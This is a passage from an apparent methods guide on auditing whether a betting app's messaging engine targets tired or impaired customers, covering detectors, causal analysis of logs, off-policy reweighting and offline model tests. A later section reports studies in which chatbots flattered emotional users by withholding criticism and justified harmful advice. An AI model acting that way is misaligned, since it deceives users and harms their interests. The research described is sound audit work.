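A customer who loses $200 and deposits another $200 within five minutes may be chasing her losses, and the app records the sequence. But deposits are also the engine's reward. If the auditor defines "impaired" as "has just deposited again", impaired customers will deposit more by definition, and the engine will appear to profit from impairment whatever their state of mind. A bonus can also cause the second deposit. The auditor can avoid both problems by identifying impairment only from repeat deposits made before a message and counting only deposits made after it as the engine's reward.

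A repeat deposit may not be impulsive, since some customers add money in small amounts to limit what they lose. A validation study could survey gamblers a few minutes after a quick repeat deposit and again the next morning, to find out how many had planned it and how many regretted it. This may be difficult, because Rockloff and colleagues found their own measures of impulsive betting too unreliable to use.

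What people write can reveal more about the cause of their distress. Most of the text research that Strümke and colleagues review concerns lasting conditions, such as diagnosed depression in Twitter users. Clinical diagnoses are hard to obtain, so researchers have often used typical online behaviour as a substitute, and models trained this way have performed poorly on other data. For passing states, *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding short written entries to sensor data improved predictions.

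Text is of little use for a betting app because its customers seldom write anything. Chatbot users write a lot, but the chatbot gets the same text as input, so the text isn't an independent measure of their state. If the chatbot responds differently to messages that sound desperate, this shows the auditor that it responds to desperate wording, but she still has to find out how many of those users were desperate.

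### Asking people during the day

Researchers check most other measures of mood against short surveys that ask people about their current state several times a day. These surveys avoid relying on memory, but they take effort to answer. Sending more surveys may not produce more answers. In the first year of the Korean study, Zhang and colleagues sent 15 prompts a day and received 6.7 answers on days when a student answered at all. By the third year they had cut the prompts to 10 and received 7.0. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* describes asking a single question on a smartwatch, which gets a better response than longer surveys.

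The missing answers are a bigger problem than their number alone would indicate, because someone who is drunk or absorbed in a game may ignore a survey prompt. The timing of the surveys also matters. The Korean students mostly answered in the daytime, and *PULSE* (2026), which concerns support for cancer survivors, uses data from 407 people who were sent surveys each morning, afternoon and evening. Neither schedule would reveal much about a customer at 2 a.m. A prompt can also change the state it measures, because a customer who has just told a researcher she is exhausted may decide to go to bed.

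Surveys also tend to measure feelings, and a customer who truthfully reports that she is stressed can still be fully able to judge an offer.

### Why tired does not mean impaired

For years, a popular theory in psychology held that self-control draws on a limited reserve, so using it for one task leaves less for the next. This effect, called ego depletion, would explain why a tired person might choose badly. In a typical experiment, half the volunteers do a task that requires self-control, such as suppressing a habitual response, while the other half do an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that requires self-control. If the theory is right, a customer who has been patient with difficult clients all day will find it harder to refuse a bonus in the evening.

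Early evidence looked strong. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall that their own review of published experiments found an effect of 0.62 standard deviations. The effect came close to zero when other researchers corrected for the tendency of small studies with striking results to get published. *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task* describes a further review that used stricter criteria, included unpublished studies, and found a reliable effect only when the second task was a standardised test.

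Several attempts to repeat the experiments also failed. Twenty-three laboratories tested 2,141 people and found no depletion. *No Evidence of the Ego-Depletion Effect across Task Characteristics and Individual Differences* (Lurquin, Michaelson and colleagues, 2016) reports a study whose plan was published in advance. It used one of the most common depleting tasks and also found no depletion. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* reports another failed attempt, using data from the large Many Labs 3 project.

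Some psychologists think these studies were not fair tests. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, objects to the task the 23 laboratories used. In the original version, volunteers got into the habit of crossing out every letter "e" in a text and then had to break that habit under more complicated rules. The replication started with the complicated rules, so the volunteers had no habit to break and may not have used much self-control. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that a later multi-site test also left the question open.

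Dang's objection is reasonable, and depletion may exist under some conditions. But the effect disappears when researchers alter a letter-crossing task, so it is a poor basis for assuming that a hard day at work leaves a customer unable to resist a bonus.

There is good evidence that lack of sleep slows people down, but a customer who types 5% slower may be just as good at turning down a bad offer. The auditor could test this by showing the same volunteers a mixture of good and bad offers on tired and rested evenings, and asking them the next day which choices they stood by. If they choose as well when tired as when rested, an engine that responds to their tiredness is not exploiting an impairment, at least for offers of that kind.

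### What a poor detector costs

Suppose the auditor settles on a detector that correctly flags 70% of impaired sessions (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 80% of the others (its specificity). Customers are impaired in 20% of sessions, and a message has an uplift of 6 points when they are impaired and 2 when they are not. Out of every 100 sessions, she would get:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
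| Impaired | 14 | 6 |
| Not impaired | 16 | 64 |
| Average uplift (points) | 3.9 | 2.3 |

More than half of the flagged sessions are false alarms. They pull the average uplift for that group down to (14 × 6 + 16 × 2)/30, or about 3.9 points, while the missed cases raise the other group to (6 × 6 + 64 × 2)/70, or about 2.3. A true gap of 4 points looks like one of 1.5. In general,

measured gap = (a − b) × true gap

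where a is the share of flagged sessions that really are impaired (here 47%) and b is the share of unflagged ones (9%). This assumes that the detector's mistakes have nothing to do with how customers respond to messages.

Existing mood detectors are much worse than this one. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.60 and its scores follow bell curves. If the auditor sets it to flag 20% of unimpaired sessions, it will flag only about 31% of impaired ones. The 4-point gap then shrinks to 0.4 points, which would take far more customers to detect.

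She can reverse the shrinkage by dividing the measured gap by a − b, but she needs the values of a and b for the customers she is studying, because both depend on how common impairment is. If customers were impaired in only 10% of sessions, the first detector would shrink the 4-point gap to 1.0, and dividing by the old value of a − b would give 2.5 rather than 4.

A poor detector can also create a gap where none exists. In the earlier example where only free time affected how customers responded, an auditor who used "night" as her detector would measure a gap of 1.6 points between flagged sessions and the rest, almost the same as the 1.5-point gap that a real 4-point effect produced in the table. Better sensitivity and specificity would not distinguish these cases if the remaining errors were still concentrated in people's free time.

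A poor detector hinders the company much less than it hinders the auditor. The company may be able to profit from exploitation using a detector that is too weak for the auditor to prove it. Messages sent at random would have an average uplift of 2.8 points. Sending them only when the model with an AUROC of 0.60 raised a flag would increase the average to 3.1, a gain of about 12%.

### The privacy objection

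An auditor checking whether a betting app recognises exhausted customers may have to build a detector that does the same. This requires intimate data about sleep, mood and behaviour, and the company could use the finished detector to target those customers. Weilnhammer and colleagues raise privacy concerns about their own method. Pai and colleagues suggest that when someone's typing slows sharply, an app could send a notification recommending a break. A betting company could send a bonus at the same moment.

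The objection is weaker where the engine already has the data. The engine can learn from deposits alone which cues are profitable to act on, so an auditor who studies the same cues gives the company little new information. Sleep records or survey answers would be valuable to the company because they would show what the cues mean. The auditor should not share them with the company, and she can limit what she collects in several ways.

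One option is to test the engine with synthetic data. The auditor invents customers, gives some of them slow typing and late hours, and looks at what the engine sends them. This puts no real person's data at risk, and she needs no fatigue detector because she decides which customers are meant to be tired. The method can show that the engine responds to these signs, but not that real exhausted people type this way or deposit more. Tests of the engine's internal workings may also show whether it has learned to represent the state behind the signs.

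A panel of volunteers can answer those questions, and researchers can limit what they collect from it. Fang and colleagues recorded how fast people typed but never the words, and rounded times to the nearest half hour. But participation can be low. Of the 4,151 trainee doctors they invited, 1,437 enrolled in the wider study, and only 366 had an iPhone, agreed to share their typing data and provided enough of it. In the data behind *PULSE*, keyboard records are sparse because participants could choose whether to share them. Heavy gamblers may be especially reluctant to let researchers track what they do at night, so a panel could miss the customers who matter most.

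With secure access, the auditor works on the company's records inside a protected system, takes away only group averages and deletes her detector afterwards. This would cover every customer, including those who would never join a volunteer panel, but it would also mean inferring their states without asking them. The auditor could use only measures already in the company's records, which rules out sleep data and survey answers. A sensible compromise would be to check the detector on a small consenting panel, have an independent body hold the panel's answers, and run the detector on the full records only to compare groups of sessions. The panel's error rates might still be wrong for other customers, and the auditor would have to allow for that when correcting her estimate.

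## Drawing causal conclusions from existing logs

Once the auditor has a measure of customers' states, she can check the company's records for signs that the engine treats impaired people differently. The records cover every customer, and she can study them without sending anyone a new offer. But the engine chose whom to message, so simply comparing who got messages can mislead her. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose her detector makes no mistakes.

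### What the log has to record

The betting app's log covers 1,500 sessions, and customers were impaired in 300 of them. The engine sent 270 messages, 90 of them in impaired sessions. Messages therefore reached 30% of impaired sessions (90 of 300) and 15% of the others (180 of 1,200). An auditor who receives only the list of sent messages can't calculate these rates, and she may be falsely reassured that two thirds of the messages went to people in a normal state. The list would look the same if customers had been impaired in half of the sessions, but then messages would have reached only 12% of impaired sessions and 24% of the others.

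The log therefore needs an entry for every occasion on which the engine could have acted.

| What to record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Every chance to act, and the action taken, including "do nothing" | To calculate message rates |
| The probability of that action under the policy | To estimate what another policy would have achieved |
| The inputs the model had at that moment | To work out what it could have responded to |
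| The model version | To compare the engine before and after retraining |
| Deposits, refunds, cancellations, new deposit limits and self-exclusions | To measure uplift and later regret |

An auditor can easily overlook the occasions when a system could have messaged someone but didn't. According to *Should I send this notification?* (2022), Twitter's push system periodically went through all its users, picked an item for each and then decided whether to send it, so it could consider a user and send nothing. Douyin's system, which Zhang and colleagues describe, is harder to log because a filter discards about 75% of the requests to consider a user before the final decision on whether to send. A log of only that final decision would miss most of the occasions when the system passed someone over. How often the system considers each user also matters. If it considered exhausted customers every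 ten minutes and rested ones every hour, with the same chance of sending a message each time, the exhausted customers would get six times as many messages. The auditor should therefore count messages per hour as well as per decision.

Some engines already calculate the probability. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a notification policy, built on the Horizon platform, that estimates the value of sending and of not sending. It sends half the time if the two values are equal, and 73% of the time if sending is worth one unit more. Because the policy retrains daily, the company has to save each probability when the policy makes the decision. An engine that uses Thompson sampling doesn't calculate the probability, but the company can estimate it by repeating the random draw many times.

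Real gambling data can fall well short of this. *Two-resolution state modelling of intermittent online gambling activity* (2026) uses 14.2 million daily records of 36,194 slot-machine players at one operator. Each record combines a player's wagers, payments and sessions for a whole day, so a deposit at 2 a.m. would look the same as one at 2 p.m. A missing day does not necessarily mean the player was inactive, and the data does not cover play with other operators.

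### When activity explains the gap

An engine that responds only to how active a customer is can still send messages more often in impaired sessions than in others. Suppose it sends messages in 40% of very active sessions and 10% of quiet ones, whatever the customer's state. If two thirds of impaired sessions are very active, compared with one sixth of the others, the message rates will be 30% and 15%, which looks like differential treatment based on impairment.

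| | Impaired sessions | Messages | Other sessions | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very active | 200 | 80 (40%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Quiet | 100 | 10 (10%) | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| All | 300 | 90 (30%) | 1,200 | 180 (15%) |

Among sessions with the same level of activity, the gap disappears. Social media companies use a similar argument in their defence. Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Algorithms and Platform Design*, a guide for judges, that platforms often explain the link between heavy use and poor mental health by saying that struggling young people use social media more.

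Engines respond to activity for ordinary commercial reasons. In the evening, Douyin's system becomes more likely to message frequent users who have not opened the app that day, and less likely to message people who seldom use it, since they are unlikely to respond.

### When activity is a symptom

A customer who is chasing her losses places bet after bet, so her impairment may be the reason she is so active. An engine that messages very active customers would then be reaching her because she is impaired, and an auditor who adjusted for activity would hide the very thing she was looking for. The two possibilities look like this, with arrows running from causes to effects:

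```
A free evening causes both:
  impaired state  <--  free evening  -->  activity  -->  message

Impairment causes the activity:
  impaired state  -->  activity  -->  message
```

*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) uses diagrams like these to decide which variables to adjust for. In the upper diagram, adjusting for activity removes a misleading association. In the lower one, it blocks the effect that the auditor wants to measure, which the paper calls overcontrol bias. As with fatigue and leisure, the log fits both diagrams equally well. Both may also be partly right, in which case adjusting blocks some of the effect, but the misleading association remains if the auditor doesn't adjust.

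The same choice can reverse a finding of discrimination. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) discusses graduate admissions in 1973 at Berkeley, which admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants. Whether this gap counts as bias against women depends on whether one includes the effect of which departments the applicants chose.

Adjusting for activity can even create a difference between impaired and rested customers where none exists. Suppose the marketing team runs a campaign that makes selected customers more active and also gets them extra messages, but the log does not record who was in it. Impaired customers are often very active because they are chasing losses. Rested customers lack that reason, so the very active ones are more likely than their impaired counterparts to be in the campaign. Among very active sessions, rested customers would then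 get more messages than impaired ones, and it would look as if the engine sends customers fewer messages when they are impaired.

Researchers often adjust for variables they shouldn't. *Doubly robust identification of treatment effects from multiple environments* (2025) cites a finding that up to two thirds of political science studies that make causal claims do this.

### Deciding what to adjust for

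*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) deals with the same dilemma in studies of racial discrimination. American lenders once refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. An analyst who adjusted for neighbourhood would find no discrimination, because the lenders discriminated by neighbourhood. But an analyst who left out a legitimate factor, such as payment history, could find discrimination where there was none.

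Their solution is to adjust only for the estimated benefit of the decision. They applied it to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York, using all the available data to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon. They then compared people with the same estimated chance and found that police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people. The gap was much larger than in a standard analysis that adjusted for everything on record.

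For the betting app, the auditor would have to choose her measure of benefit carefully. If she used the engine's own measure, the uplift in deposits, she could count the targeting she was looking for as justified, because exhausted customers may get more messages precisely because messages work better on them. She could instead use the estimated increase in deposits that the customer does not later regret, although regret is hard to measure. If impaired and rested customers had the same estimate but the impaired ones got more messages, better service would not explain the difference.

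Comparing similar people still won't show how the engine identifies them. An exercise in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) audits an AI agent's log by comparing its treatment of men and women at equal risk. The audit can detect a disparity but can't show whether the agent used its guess about a person's sex or something correlated with it.

The auditor can also use the time a variable was measured to decide whether to adjust for it. Tonight's impairment may have raised the customer's activity tonight, but it cannot have changed her activity over the previous month. It is therefore safer to adjust for her usual activity on that day of the week, though this won't account for an unusually free evening. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) recommends an audit record that lists each variable's role, such as a mediator (a step between cause and effect) or a stand-in for the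 outcome, and the period it covers. The auditor should write this record before looking at the results, so that she can't choose the adjustment that gives the answer she prefers.

Jung and colleagues also test how strong a missing factor would have to be to explain a disparity. A simple version for the betting app is

gap explained = increase in message rate × difference in how common the factor is

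In the table, being very active raises the message rate by 30 points and is 50 points more common in impaired sessions, which accounts for the full 15-point gap. An unrecorded factor that raised the message rate by 10 points would explain only 10 points of the gap, even if it were present in every impaired session and no others.

### Comparing a customer with herself

Comparing the same customer's tired and rested nights removes the effect of her stable characteristics, such as a gambling disorder or a high income. The auditor must still assume that nothing else relevant differs between those nights. If she is usually tired on Saturdays, the comparison also includes the effect of Saturday's matches, so it is better to compare her tired Saturdays with her rested ones.

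Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *When Category Means Move* how much this kind of comparison can leave uncorrected. They used logs from a video app that sometimes replaced a recommended video with a random one. For the same users and videos, people watched 34% of a video on average when the system had chosen it and 13% when it had been inserted at random. Estimates of how much people liked each category of video would therefore have been far too high if they were based on the ordinary logs.

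They then subtracted each user's own average from the ordinary data. This, together with an overall level taken from the random insertions, removed 80% of the error in the category averages, but only 21% of the error in how the categories compared with one another. The second result matters more to an auditor, because she is comparing tired nights with rested ones. Subtracting the averages removed each user's general tendency to watch a lot, but it could not correct for the system having matched particular users with particular videos.

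The method also works only for customers whom the auditor can observe in both states. It therefore excludes someone who is exhausted every night, although she may be the most at risk.

### Reweighting by the logged probabilities

An engine that keeps experimenting leaves some chance in its decisions, which the auditor can use to estimate how a different policy would have performed. Suppose that at 1 a.m. the engine messages 80% of customers who are making typing errors and 20% of those who are typing cleanly. A policy that ignored typing but sent the same number of messages would message half of each group. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the standard formula:

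estimated value = average of (new policy's probability ÷ old policy's probability) × outcome

Both probabilities refer to the action the engine actually took. The weight is larger the more likely the new policy is to take that action, relative to the engine.

| | Sessions | Deposits | Weight | Weighted deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors, message | 800 | 80 | 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 | 50 |
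| Typing errors, no message | 200 | 8 | 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 | 20 |
| Clean typing, message | 200 | 10 | 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 | 25 |
| Clean typing, no message | 800 | 24 | 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 | 15 |
| Total | 2,000 | 122 | | 110 |

The engine got 122 deposits, and the policy that ignores typing would have got about 110, so the engine gains about 12 deposits by responding to typing errors. This doesn't prove that fatigue explains the gain, because some of those customers may have made errors while typing with one hand on a crowded bus.

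The auditor can also use the logged probabilities to compare a message's uplift between sessions that her detector flags and sessions that it does not, at the same hour and with the same inputs. The gambling studies could not make this comparison. Free time could still account for a difference in uplift, because the messages were partly random but the customers' tiredness was not.

These estimates depend on the logged probabilities being right and the log including everything that influenced the engine's choice. If a marketing manager overruled the engine for certain customers and nobody recorded it, the weights would be wrong. The outcome of a session also has to depend only on the action in that session, which is doubtful for a betting app because a free bet at 11 p.m. can lead to a deposit at 2 a.m. The auditor could treat the whole evening as one action and multiply the weights, but just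 three decisions with weights of 2.5 would give a combined weight of about 16.

Finally, the engine must have taken each action that the new policy would take at least some of the time. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) notes that existing methods can't evaluate actions that the old policy never tried. The Twitter study considered only fixed rules, which always make the same decision in the same circumstances, so logs from such a rule couldn't be reweighted. Rare actions are also a problem, because they can get very large weights. If the engine had messaged only 1% of the customers who typed cleanly, each of those messages would have a weight of 50, so a single lucky deposit would count as 50 deposits.

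How much data the auditor needs therefore depends heavily on how the engine behaved. In a simulation by Douglas and colleagues, 1,000 records from a policy that concentrated on promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from one that chose evenly among 10,000 items. The concentrated records were much more relevant because the policy they were evaluating also favoured promising items.

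Companies already use these methods to choose between versions of their own systems. Horizon runs its estimators on the logs automatically, and the results determine which notification policies are tested live. *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that estimates from logs were consistent enough with live results for the team to rely on them in many of its studies. An auditor could reasonably ask such a company for the same records.

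### Before and after retraining

Suppose that before an update, messages reached 20% of impaired sessions and 15% of others, and afterwards 30% and 17%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 13. We can attribute the extra 8 points to the update if anything else that changed at the time would have affected both kinds of session equally. A new football season might affect them unequally if it led to more late nights and the engine sent more messages on those nights. The comparison is stronger if the company gives the new version to some customers earlier than others.

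Customer activity is also a problem here, since a new version that sends more messages can make customers more active. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) examines this kind of before-and-after comparison and finds that adjusting for such a variable and leaving it out are both hard to justify, because each works only if the variable is harmless to begin with.

A learning system may also change without an announced update. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a Chinese short-video platform that asked 28 celebrities to record videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in 2022, the platform made these videos more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of those users with 100,000 others. The users who got the boost spent 14.75%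 more time on the app during those hours. For eight weeks after the boost ended, their late-night use stayed about 4% to 7% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the videos revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had underestimated. After the campaign, it continued to recommend more related material, including games and anime. If their explanation is right, a campaign meant to get people to go to bed led the recommender to recommend material that kept them up.

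They checked whether the system or the users had changed by using the relation

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played

The recommendations changed, which suggests the system was a cause. But users also played a larger share of what it recommended in almost every category, so a change in the users could be part of the explanation. An auditor of the betting app should likewise measure the number of messages sent separately from deposits per message. If only deposits per message rise after an update, the engine is not contacting impaired customers more often, although its new wording may work better on them.

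### Outcomes that should not move

The auditor can test her method on something that the suspected targeting could not have affected. Luo and colleagues found that the sleep campaign made no difference to live-stream viewing, which the boost did not apply to, or to people who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. They first identified these people from behaviour during the campaign, which could itself have influenced who stayed up, but they got similar results using behaviour from before it.

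In the betting app, a newsletter that staff schedule by hand would serve the same purpose. If, after all the adjustments, the newsletter also appears to reach impaired customers more often, those customers probably differ from the rest in some way that the auditor has missed. She could also look at offers sent the previous afternoon, because tonight's exhaustion cannot have caused them. These checks can detect a missed factor only if it also affects the newsletter or the earlier offers.

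### Clock changes, late results and paydays

An outside event sometimes changes many people's states at once, at a time that neither they nor the engine controlled. If the engine's behaviour changes too, the event may have caused it. The auditor has to assume that the event affects messages only through the state she is studying.

People lose sleep when clocks go forward in spring. NC State's *Daylight Saving Time Spells Bad News for Healthy Habits* describes research that compared Americans whose clocks changed with those whose clocks did not. After the spring change, people ate more processed snacks, especially later in the day, and went to the gym less. The autumn change had no significant effect on snacking, as one might expect if lost sleep caused the spring increase.

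Clock changes affect more than sleep, however. The JPMorgan Chase Institute compared card spending in Los Angeles with spending in Phoenix, where clocks do not change. According to CBS News, most of the effect came in autumn, when people cut their spending. Nobody loses an hour of sleep in autumn, so earlier darkness is a more likely reason than fatigue. The effect on sleep is also brief. *The sleep loss insult of Spring Daylight Savings in the US* (2020) reports that Twitter users adjusted to the loss within 48 hours.

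With such a short window, the auditor needs a lot of data. Suppose the clock change raises the share of impaired sessions from 20% to 25%, and the engine messages 30% of impaired sessions and 15% of others. The overall message rate then rises by only 0.75 percentage points. She would need roughly 40,000 sessions from each group to detect that increase reliably, even if every session were independent.

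A negative result would not rule out targeting, because an engine that uses only the time of day would not respond to the lost sleep. A positive result would not prove that people were impaired. *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback* reports an experiment in which two nights of restricted sleep did not make people more inclined to gamble, but the participants did not see the results of their bets as they went along. The researchers suggest that tired people in other studies may have gambled more because they had trouble learning from earlier results. That would matter in a betting app, where users do see their results.

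Match results can change people's moods in an evening. *Unexpected but Incidental Positive Outcomes Predict Real-World Gambling* found that New Yorkers gambled more on the lottery when local teams did better than expected. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why Sports Wins and Sunshine May Lead You to Gamble* puts the increase at about $160,000 on a day with several surprise wins. Arnesen and Matsuzawa (2025), in *Sports Betting Legalization Amplifies Emotional Cues & Intimate Partner Violence*, found that legal betting increased the effect of surprise home defeats on reported violence between partners by 10 percentage points. The effect was larger around paydays and in states with mobile betting.

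A late goal changes a betting customer's balance as well as her mood. *Gamblers Learn from Experience* partly deals with this by assuming that, for a given person and number of bets, the number of correct predictions in a week is due to luck. But luck still changes how much money she has and what she wants to bet on. InGame, a trade publication, reports a study in which people moved to bets with longer odds after a losing day but did not raise their stakes. An engine that offered long-odds promotions the next morning might only be following demand. The auditor could reduce the problem by studying customers whose favourite team lost a match they had not bet on.

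Staggered paydays, used in the payday loan research, have a similar weakness because they change how much money people have and may not affect their judgement.

### Reading regret from reversals

A customer who regrets a deposit may ask for a refund, set a deposit limit, turn off notifications or exclude herself from gambling. The auditor can count how often customers take these steps within, for example, three days of receiving a message in each state.

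She should calculate them per session, because a message changes who deposits. Suppose that in 100 exhausted sessions without a message, customers make 4 deposits and reverse 0.4 of them on average. In 100 similar sessions with a message, they make 12 deposits and reverse 2.4. The share of deposits reversed rises from 10% to 20%, but the messages account for 8 extra deposits and 2 extra reversals, which is one reversal for every four extra deposits. Looking only at people who deposited would hide this, since it mixes customers who would have deposited anyway with those who did so because of the message. *Post-treatment problems* (2025) warns more generally against selecting people by something the treatment influenced.

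Counting reversals misses many customers who regret a deposit. A customer may have lost the money by morning, leaving nothing to refund. She may be embarrassed to contact support, or may never have learned that she could set a limit. Some people stop using the app, and the company cannot tell whether they have given up gambling or gone to a competitor. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that estimates from logs can be biased when outcomes are missing for reasons related to the outcomes themselves. A plausible example is customers closing their accounts because they regret a deposit.

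The undercount can also differ between states. Suppose customers regret 40% of the deposits they make when exhausted and 20% of those they make when rested. They reverse every regretted deposit they can, but they have already gambled away the money in three quarters of the exhausted cases and one quarter of the rested ones. The auditor will find reversal rates of 10% for exhausted customers and 15% for rested ones. An auditor who used these rates to measure regret would wrongly conclude that customers are less likely to regret the deposits they make when exhausted.

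Some reversals are also part of the reward. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* recommends that companies monitor opt-outs, muting, complaints and the risk that people will uninstall the app. These are sensible things to monitor, but each becomes a poor measure of regret once a company trains a system to avoid it. The latest version of Douyin's system, which is penalized when people turn off notifications, reduced the number who did so by 1.9%. People may have been happier with its messages, or it may have learned to send the unwelcome ones to people who rarely change their settings.

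Reversals can also overstate regret, since customers sometimes cancel a duplicate payment or ask for a refund because the app failed. The auditor could estimate both kinds of error by asking a random sample of depositors a day or two later, including many who reversed nothing, whether they would make the same deposit again.

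## Testing the model offline

The company's logs cover only the situations that arose. With a copy of the engine, the auditor can create other situations and test them as often as she likes, without sending anyone an offer. The copy should be the version that was live at the time, together with any rules the company applies around it. If the betting app limits customers to one bonus a week, for example, the model might favour a 2 a.m. bonus every night, but each customer would receive at most one a week.

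### Four checks on a suspect model

Strümke and colleagues propose four questions for an auditor who suspects that a model exploits a vulnerability.

They first ask whether the data contain enough information about the vulnerability. A model can only transform its inputs, so it cannot recover information missing from them. If the betting app's inputs looked the same on exhausted nights as on rested ones, the engine could not single out the exhausted nights. This check could clear a model but rarely will, since even the hour of day carries some information about fatigue.

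An auditor can also test whether the model treats vulnerable people differently. She can compare the model's scores for people known to be vulnerable with its scores for a control group, or train a second model to detect the vulnerability and check how often both models pick out the same people.

If the model is a neural network, the auditor can also test whether it represents the vulnerability internally. The auditor can feed it data from vulnerable people and others, record the activations (the numbers that its internal layers produce), and check whether they separate the two groups.

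Finally, they ask whether the model gives heavy weight to inputs associated with the vulnerability. Tools such as SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, and a psychologist can judge what the important inputs reveal. In the betting app, the hour would probably get a heavy weight whether night messages worked because people were tired or because they had free time. The weights can therefore help identify which inputs to test, but they don't show why those inputs matter.

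Strümke and colleagues had no suitable data to test any of this on. They consider it too risky to collect labelled data on vulnerable people and suggest synthetic data instead. They also expect that only regulators will be able to demand access to commercial models.

### Higher scores for impulsive people

One of their examples is a model that chooses whom to show adverts. If it picks significantly more people with low impulse control as potential buyers, they conclude that it is "likely to exploit knowledge of the low impulse control".

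High scores for impulsive people don't show that a model targets their impulsivity. If they would buy more anyway, a model that predicts purchases will score them highly even when the advert has no effect on them. The model might also have used income or past orders, which can differ between impulsive people and others for reasons unrelated to impulsivity.

The comparison is more useful if the scores estimate uplift and the auditor compares people with similar incomes and order histories. Even then, equal scores would not rule out targeting. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical retailer that infers from purchases which customers are pregnant and sends them adverts for baby products. To hide this, it also sends the adverts to customers who are not pregnant but rarely look at its marketing. Pregnancy no longer predicts who gets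 the adverts, although the retailer is still using it to choose recipients. A betting engine could produce the same pattern by accident if it sent bonuses to exhausted customers and also to rested ones who had muted the app.

To get past these problems, the auditor has to change something and see whether the engine's decisions change.

### Replaying recorded sessions

The simplest test is to change the inputs. The auditor replays a recorded session, checks that the copy of the engine reproduces the original decision, then changes only the hour, the session length or the recent losses and runs the session again. If the engine uses Thompson sampling, she has to run each version of the session many times and compare how often the engine sends a bonus.

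If the bonuses change, the input caused the change, which is a firmer conclusion than the logs allow. But the test does not establish anything about the customer's state.

A negative result can mislead if the auditor changes one input at a time. Suppose the engine sends bonuses at these rates:

| | No recent losses | Lost $200 in the past hour |
|---|---|---|
| 6 p.m. | 10% | 10% |
| 1 a.m. | 10% | 40% |

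If an auditor starts from a 6 p.m. session with no losses, changing only the hour or only the losses makes no difference. The auditor would find the 40% only by changing both.

The more inputs she changes, though, the more likely she is to create an impossible session. She might give a customer six hours of continuous play when the log shows that he opened the app ten minutes ago, or move an afternoon football match to 4 a.m. The engine never learned from such cases, so its response to them may be arbitrary. She should keep to combinations that appear in the log. If two inputs almost always change together, she may have too few realistic combinations to separate their effects.

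Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, ran a version of this test on seven chatbots, using 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. They first presented each post as a story about somebody else and recorded whether the model criticized the narrator's behavior. When they then presented the posts as the user's own messages, between 28% and 46% of those criticisms disappeared, depending on the model.

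Li and colleagues then added a description of the user's recent mood, leaving the post unchanged. Averaged across the models, the share of withheld criticism rose by 12.9 percentage points for a lonely user, 10.3 for a distressed one and 7.8 for a joyful one. The increase for joy was about three quarters of the increase for distress, so most of the apparent effect of distress may come from mentioning any emotion at all. An auditor of the betting app needs a similar control, such as moving a session from 10 a.m. to noon, to measure how much the engine reacts to changes that should not matter.

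The effect also depended on where the mood was stated. Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses changed little when the mood appeared in its background instructions, but it withheld 16 points more criticism when users said they were distressed. A replay should therefore present the cue in the same form as the real system does.

These results show that the models treat people differently, but not why they learned to. Some of the different treatment may be kindness. Asking a chatbot to explain itself would not settle the question, because the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues readily justified harmful advice as good for the user.

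### Retraining without the suspect inputs

The auditor can also remove the hour, session length and recent losses from the data, retrain the engine and compare its decisions with the original's. She should retrain a second copy with all the inputs, because two engines trained on the same data can differ by chance.

If removing inputs makes the extra messages in impaired sessions disappear, the engine needed those inputs to produce the messages. It may not have used the inputs to detect impairment, though. The hour of day, for example, is also its best indicator of when people have free time.

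If the extra messages remain, the engine may be using other proxies. Datta and colleagues found this when they trained a model to predict income from about 48,000 census records. They left out marital status, but the model used relationship status, which is nearly the same. When they removed that too and retrained, the new model contained another proxy, a combination of age, sex and capital losses. A betting engine that loses access to the hour might likewise use the time since the last payment or the kind of match being shown.

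Datta and colleagues instead look for proxies inside the model. They break it into its component calculations and measure how strongly each one's result is associated with the protected information and how much it influences the final output. A component counts as *proxy use* if both measures exceed thresholds that the auditor sets. Both are required because a model can calculate something related to pregnancy without the result affecting any decision. The auditor can then replace an objectionable component with a constant and leave the rest of the model almost unchanged. In one test, they planted a proxy for alcohol use in a model that predicted students' grades, and their method found it wherever they put it.

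People still have to decide which proxies are acceptable. Another model that predicted grades used whether a student studied very little, which also indicated drinking. Datta and colleagues considered this legitimate because study time obviously affects grades. The hour of day poses the same problem in the betting app.

Their software worked on fairly simple models, such as decision trees and linear models, and they thought deep learning would need new techniques. It could also miss proxies that are weak individually but have a large effect together. The method requires data on the protected characteristic, so for the betting app the auditor would need sessions in which she knew which users were exhausted.

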